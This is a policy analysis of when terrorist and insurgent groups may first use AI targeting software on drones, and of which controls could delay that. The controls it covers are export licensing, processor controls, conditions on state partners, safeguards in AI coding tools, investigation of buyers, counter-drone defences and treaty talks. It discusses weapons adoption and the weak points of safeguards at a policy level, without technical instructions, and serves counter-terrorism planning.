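The forecast changes most when it covers a typical group instead of the first one. Replacing the two-year lag with the ten-year median for commercial drones moves the middle dates to mid-2036 and mid-2037. Those dates are probably too late, because later groups should benefit most from being able to copy the software for free. Still, a forecast of 2028 more likely means one group using a few guided drones that year than dozens of groups having them.

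### Small cells

The record contains no successes by small cells, so their adoption lag cannot be measured. Paterson and Khalil list plots in Western countries to fly explosives on drones, all of which ended in arrests. The plots include Rezwan Ferdaus's in 2011, two in the United States in 2024, one against Belgian politicians in October 2025 and one in Queensland in November 2025. In the Queensland case, police arrested seven people and found 20 kg of explosive material and a drone-mounted bomb.

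From 2013 to 2025, no small cell carried out a successful explosive drone attack in a Western country. A common rule of thumb for events that have never happened estimates the chance of one in the next year by adding two to the number of years observed and dividing one by the result. Thirteen years without an attack gives one in fifteen, or about 7% a year. Over the four years from 2027 to 2030, the rule gives a 22% chance of at least one such attack. The rule doesn't account for the recent rise in plots, so the real chance may be higher.

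Few such attackers would need targeting software, because their targets are mostly buildings and crowds, and police rarely jam drones in Western cities. If one successful attack in five used the software, the chance of a successful attack with it by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. If the share were between one in ten and two in five, the chance would be between 2% and 9%. Forecasting routine use makes little sense for a cell that expects to attack only once.

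### Why it might come later

Sceptics point out that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Most groups prefer methods that work because failure wastes scarce money and exposes their members, and testing gives the police more chances to find them. The brief forecasts that AI will modestly improve the competence of less skilled attackers.

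CSIS also doubts that sponsors will share advanced AI freely. States usually want to keep their proxies' attacks deniable and limited, and a proxy with advanced AI might develop abilities that its sponsor did not foresee or want. Iran's caution with the Shahed-136 fits this argument, as does the half-year delay in the estimate, though a sceptic would make the delay longer.

Earlier warnings have also been premature. Broekaert and Clarke note that analysts have long discussed terrorists using self-driving cars to deliver bombs, which has not happened, and that forecasts about virtual reality misjudged how Islamic State adopts technology. They expect the group's branches to adopt some of the methods developed in Ukraine for flying drones under jamming, possibly including navigation by camera, but not to match Ukraine's AI drones. Even then, they think simple one-way drones may be more cost-effective.

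Although the 80% figure is good evidence about typical attacks, it is poor evidence about the first use of something new. Islamic State still used guns and car bombs for most of its attacks while it was dropping bombs from quadcopters in Mosul. The figure also covers terrorism in general, whereas the most likely first users of targeting software are insurgents who attack defended bases and lose drones to jammers every week. Sceptics have also been wrong, as the Gillis were in 2016 when they judged drones worse than mortars and car bombs.

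### Why it might come sooner

Fishman thinks attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons are inevitable and will probably happen "within the next few years". He argues mainly that armies hold back because the software makes mistakes, and terrorists mind mistakes much less. A freely available model that is too unreliable for the front in Ukraine could be good enough for an attack on civilians. He also recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda and its associates were not using social media, which they were doing in earnest three years later.

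That three-year lag is close to the estimate for sponsored groups, so Fishman's forecast is largely consistent with the middle dates. However, he wrote most of the article in late 2024, and two years have passed since then without a documented case. He also discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

Tolerance for mistakes helps a group less than it seems to, because it only removes the need for accurate recognition. The drone still has to carry the right parts, fly, and steer itself into something. A group that does not care whom it hits also has the least use for software that finds a particular target, since a bomb or a drone flown to a fixed point will do. Tolerance helps most when a group wants to hit moving vehicles, or people in a general category, and accepts being wrong fairly often. Such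 groups exist, which is a good reason to set the quick value for fitting and testing at one year.

### Signs that would change the estimate

Several developments should bring the dates forward:

- **A sponsor hands over guided drones.** This would end the wait for sponsored groups. It would also help independent ones, which might buy, capture or copy them.
- **People who have worked with guided drones join a group.** Trained people have probably done more than any product to end long delays in Africa and Pakistan, so their arrival could justify taking a year or more off that group's date.
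- **Fibre-optic drones stop getting through.** The clearest place to watch is southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah would have both the motive and the engineers to switch.
- **Supporters move from ideas to results.** Working code or film of test flights on the forums that Broekaert and Clarke monitor would mean much more than another discussion of what chatbots might do.
- **Known buyers change their orders.** A purchasing network that starts to buy computers for processing video along with its usual drones may be preparing to fit guidance, though surveyors and film-makers buy similar equipment.
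- **Prototypes turn up.** Islamic State's home-made jet engine and the Houthis' fuel cells both came to light before either had any known effect in battle, so early attempts at guidance may well do the same.

The forecast dates should move later if a group gets guidance software, tries it and returns to human pilots. They should also move later if several groups under heavy jamming keep using cables through 2028, which would suggest that the cable is a lasting substitute and that the half-year allowed for weak need is too short. An official warning that names no attack, wreck or group should not change the dates.

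If no case of either kind has been documented by mid-2029, the slow values in the table will look more realistic than the middle ones, and the forecast should move later by more than the time that has passed. An analyst should first allow for the time investigators need to examine a wreck and publish their findings.

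## Choosing controls for software that can be copied

If the middle estimates are right, governments and companies have about a year and a half before a state-backed group first uses terminal guidance in an attack, and about two and a half years before an independent group does. Governments cannot recall targeting software once copies are circulating, so controls have to work before it leaks or act on the people, parts and aircraft still needed to use it.

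### Licensing targeting software

Countries that belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement already require an export licence for some targeting software. The Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) covers equipment specially designed for military use that acquires, tracks or recognises targets. A program needs a licence if it runs such equipment, or if it was specially designed or modified to let unlisted equipment do a listed item's military job, as when software turns a camera drone into a guided weapon. An ordinary computer with that software installed also counts as military equipment.

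A firm in a member country therefore needs a licence to sell finished drone guidance software abroad. This adds little to the costs of arms makers, which already apply for licences for their other products. The phrase "specially designed" weakens the control because it excludes software trained to recognise lorries for traffic surveys, which will also recognise army lorries.

The list also has little force in some of the countries that matter most. China and Iran are not members, and a footnote records that Russia and Ukraine, the heaviest users of targeting software, view it only as a reference. Members have since revised the list, most recently in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

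American rules divide the work similarly. The State Department licenses military items, including software written for them, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items. Software that its author has published generally falls outside the Commerce Department's rules. In January 2025 the department announced a licence requirement for the most powerful AI models, with an exemption for those their developers had published. It dropped the rule four months later.

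### Why published code falls outside

The main exemption, the *General Software Note*, covers software that shops sell to anyone without restriction and that buyers can install without much help. It also covers software "in the public domain", meaning that its owner has put no limits on passing it on. Copyright does not count as a limit, so open-source code, which anyone may copy and change, qualifies.

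It is less clear whether the exemption covers code written for a weapon. In the Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021), the exemption applies to all software controls, including those on munitions. In an older EU regulation reproduced by Lexploria, it applies only to the dual-use categories. The Wassenaar munitions list exempts public-domain technology, meaning know-how, but has no matching exemption for software. A developer who publishes military code may therefore break the law in one country and not in another. However, most of the code that would help an armed group began as civilian software and is exempt everywhere.

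New America's *Export Controls and Open Source Software* explains that Wassenaar members consider whether they can control a product effectively before adding it to the dual-use list. The exemption for published code therefore does not show that the code is harmless. Privacy International's *Open-source software* also concludes that the Wassenaar controls do not cover open-source software, with some complications for encryption.

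Governments can narrow the exemption. Wassenaar members did not extend the retail part of it to encryption software, and the United States has done something similar for printable guns. In 2013 the State Department ordered a group in Texas to take down files for a 3D-printable gun. People had downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed online. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post ready-to-print files for a gun's main part, even though publication would normally exempt them.

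UNIDIR's *Do not try this at home!* (2025) reports that police worldwide have seized steadily more 3D-printed guns since 2020, with the highest numbers in North America, Europe and Australia. Some of the rise must come from police looking harder, and the American rule may have kept some new designs offline. But the rule has not visibly reduced the number of printed guns, and a similar rule for targeting code would probably do no better against code that people have already copied.

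### Processors

A government could require a licence for the small onboard processors that run targeting software. The United States has required licences for the most powerful AI chips since 2022, but those chips are made for data centres and are far more powerful than anything a small drone carries.

Extending the rules to smaller processors would affect a large civilian market, because security cameras, cars, farm machinery and warehouse robots all use them to interpret video. Suppose sellers received 100,000 orders a year for these processors, ten of them for armed groups, and a screening system caught nine of the ten while wrongly flagging 1% of honest buyers. Officials would have to investigate about 1,000 honest customers to find the nine buying for armed groups.

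Hardware controls also have a discouraging record, although China's measures made drones scarcer in Myanmar. A group needs one processor per drone, and an order for a few dozen processors looks like an order from any small firm.

### Conditions on what partners receive

A state that gives drones to an ally can ask it to promise not to pass them on, count how many it uses and require it to return the rest. Software allows stronger conditions. The supplier can encrypt the program, as Ukraine does on its own drones, restrict it to particular aircraft, or make it stop working unless someone renews it.

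A unit under heavy jamming may be unable to renew expiring software, so an expiry date set too early could disable its drones in the middle of a battle. Promises alone are a weaker control than expiry dates, as the diversion of European navigation modules to Myanmar's army showed.

It also helps to have fewer holders, because a single leak can supply every group. If each holder has the same yearly chance of leaking the program, independently of the others, then:

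chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − chance per holder)^(number of holders)

If each of 20 holders has a 5% chance of leaking the software in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 64%, and the first leak comes after about a year and a half on average. With five holders, the chance falls to 23% and the first leak takes more than four years on average. Nobody knows the true rate, but it is surely higher for a militia than for a ministry, so one careless partner could add more risk than several careful ones.

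These conditions apply to few groups, but those groups are the most likely to adopt the software first. A sponsor that wants its proxy to have the software will not impose them, although even Iran has kept its best drones under tight control.

### Publication and AI coding tools

Researchers and firms can publish only part of their work. They can describe a method without releasing the trained model, or release a model that recognises vehicles but not the part that steers an aircraft towards one. Withholding work reduces outside scrutiny of it and deprives civilians of useful tools, since the same tracking software keeps a camera on a skier or a missing hiker. It also hinders defenders, who need to study targeting software to design decoys against it.

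Withholding software matters most for complete packages tested on a common aircraft. A group with pilots but no programmers could use such a package, but with only a paper or a general recognition model it would still have most of the work to do. Withholding has no effect on what is already public.

Companies that run AI coding tools can train them to refuse requests for weapon guidance, watch for patterns across many requests, close accounts and tell the police. These safeguards burden civilian developers, whose questions about tracking and steering may look much the same. No one has measured how the safeguards have affected armed groups. In the forecast, coding agents save an independent group about half a year, so even perfect safeguards would delay its first use only from mid-2029 to about the start of 2030.

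Safeguards will do less in practice, because a group can run a published model on its own computer, where no company sees the requests. Safeguards still cost little compared with a licensing system, and a suspicious request can lead the police to someone they did not know about.

### Investigating buyers

Sellers who know what to look for can report odd orders without a new law. Islamic State's buyers, for example, placed identical orders on a single day. A customs service can compare the reports with parts recovered from wrecks.

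In 2023 British police arrested a doctoral student who was using a 3D printer to build drones for Islamic State, according to Paterson and Khalil. The recent plots to fly explosives on drones in Western countries also ended in arrests. These cases show that investigation works against small cells, at least in countries with strong police forces, though arrest counts omit anyone who escaped notice.

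Investigation works less well against groups that hold land and buy through traders in other countries, as Islamic State did. It also intrudes on privacy, more so if governments demand records of every hobbyist's purchases. Governments would do better to concentrate on unusual combinations of orders, addresses and payments.

UNIDIR found that knowledge, more than hardware, is common to most improvised weapons programmes, and it recommends identifying the people and online communities that pass skills on. This approach is well suited to targeting software because, although a program is easy to hide, the person who can make it work on a particular aircraft has to talk to pilots, visit workshops and attend test flights.

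### Defences that work without the pilot's radio link

Jamming is not enough to stop a drone that can finish its attack without an operator. Defenders have to find the aircraft itself and then shoot it down, catch it in a net, keep it out with a barrier or mislead its software with decoys. Equipment that detects drones by their radio signals will miss one that sends none.

Paterson and Khalil point out that no single system deals with every drone. Radar may miss the smallest ones, and each installation protects only a small area and needs someone to watch it all the time. A crowded city has far more possible targets than any police force could equip with these defences, and a drone shot down there can fall on people. The European Union's Drone Wall, a planned chain of drone defences, has stalled for lack of coordination and political support.

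Governments have made more progress on legal powers. Britain expanded police powers against drones in 2021, and the Safer Skies Act of December 2025 gave American state and local police authority to protect certain sites. Drone makers, however, are loosening their controls. In November 2025 the largest manufacturer announced that it would replace its hard flight blocks with warnings worldwide, as it had already done in the United States. Paterson and Khalil want governments to agree on common safety features for manufacturers. These would help more against careless pilots and poorly prepared attackers than against groups that build their own aircraft.

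These defences are expensive, but nets and guns at an army base will be useful against the fibre-optic drones that some armed groups already have, even if the forecast for targeting software is several years too early.

### What international agreements can do

The Security Council passed resolution 2370 in August 2017, weeks after Iraqi forces retook Mosul from Islamic State. It builds on resolution 1373 of 2001, which obliges every state to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, and it names drones and their components. UNIDIR cites resolution 2370 as a rare rule that covers guns, home-made bombs and drones together. A state can use it to justify prosecuting a supplier or to ask another state for help. National law determines whether a program counts as a component.

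In October 2022 the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of the internet, new payment methods and drones. The committee promised guidance on all three, and in December 2023 it adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles, which advise states on regulating drones, working with industry and protecting likely targets. Neither document is binding. They can help a government without a drone law write one, but they do little in a country whose government does not control its borders.

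All three concern terrorism, so they leave out many armed groups, most of which are not on the terrorist list of the state where they operate. One government may treat a Colombian guerrilla unit or a Burmese militia as a terrorist organisation while a neighbouring government does not, and a supplier can be based in the neighbouring country.

The talks in Geneva cover all armed conflicts but are less advanced. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 members decide by consensus, so opposition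 from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate for a treaty. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a treaty.

GGE on LAWS's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks, even if a person sets the kinds of target in advance. Terminal guidance onto a vehicle that a pilot has chosen would fall outside this definition, so the experts are not negotiating about the software that armed groups will probably use first.

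The draft does not prohibit armed groups from acquiring such weapons. It states that the laws of war bind every party to a conflict, including in civil wars, so they apply even to a group that has signed no treaty. A commander who sends an indiscriminate weapon into a market can face prosecution whether or not his group accepts those laws. The draft also requires states to suppress violations on their territory, though a state fighting a rebel army may have no police in the areas the rebels hold.

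The draft would do more about supply. It would bar states from transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and it recommends that weapons be able to shut themselves down, which would also help if someone captured them. But a sponsor could argue that its weapon is lawful when used properly, and Iran, the most important sponsor, is not a party to the convention.

A binding protocol could also come too late. The convention's last two protocols each took about three years to enter into force after adoption. At that pace, one adopted at the end of 2028 would apply from late 2031, more than three years after the middle estimate for when a sponsored group first uses terminal guidance.

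Dozens of armed groups have signed pledges against anti-personnel mines through the Swiss organisation Geneva Call. Groups that want recognition as a future government have the most reason to sign, while those that profit from terror have almost no reason to. A pledge on autonomous weapons might influence the groups that want recognition.

### Is delay worth its price?

Critics who consider software controls futile argue that the controls have to work everywhere because a group needs only one copy, and that much of the useful code is already public. Licensing also burdens people who obey it, including researchers and small firms whose work is mostly civilian. The printable gun is good evidence for this view, since people had already copied the files by the time the government ordered them removed.

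Supporters of controls reply that a copied file still has to be made into a working weapon. A printed gun can fire with little adjustment, but guidance software has to suit a particular camera, processor and aircraft, and recognition models need new images as the enemy changes its camouflage. A leaked copy therefore becomes somewhat less useful over time, and a group without engineers may never get it to work. On this view, controls can keep working systems scarce even if the ideas behind them become known.

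Both sides may agree that a control only delays adoption and still need to judge how much the delay helps. Suppose a group under heavy jamming launches 20 drones a month and three hit, and that guidance would raise this to eight. A year's delay would prevent 60 hits. For a group that faces no jamming, guidance might raise the monthly hits from ten to 12, and the same delay would prevent 24. Delay helps most where defenders depend on jammers, and they can use the extra year to buy other defenses. If they don't, the guided attacks will be just as effective when they come.

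The supporters have the better argument about finished, tested packages that only a few states and firms hold. In the forecast, an independent group reaches first use a year earlier if an ally shares such a package, so preventing the transfer would delay first use by about a year. The sceptics are right about general recognition software and anything already published. A government that tried to license both kinds would spend most of its effort on general and published software, which it cannot control.

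### The options in order

The table ranks the options by how many armed groups they reach and how soon. The rankings are rough because nobody has tested any of these measures against a group that uses targeting software.

| Option | Groups it reaches | Earliest effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defences that need no radio link to cut | all that attack defended places | months, as sites get equipment | each system protects a small area |
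| 2. Investigating buyers | most that buy parts abroad | at once, under existing law | weak where the police are weak |
| 3. Safeguards in coding tools | groups that rely on online tools | at once | saves half a year at most |
| 4. Conditions on partners | the few that states supply | with the next delivery | sponsors may not want them |
| 5. Publication choices | groups without programmers | with the next release | no effect on published code |
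| 6. Licensing software | groups that would buy a finished product | already law for military products | exempts published code; not all states take part |
| 7. Controls on small processors | in principle all that make their own | a year or more | heavy cost to civilian buyers |
| 8. Rules from Geneva | parties to armed conflicts | about 2031 if binding | leaves out terminal guidance |

A government concerned mainly with the first group to use the software would rank these controls differently. Conditions on partners would come first, because sponsored groups are likely to be the earliest users and a state can refuse or restrict deliveries it controls. A government with no such partners could do little about sponsored supply except intercept shipments and pressure the sponsor.
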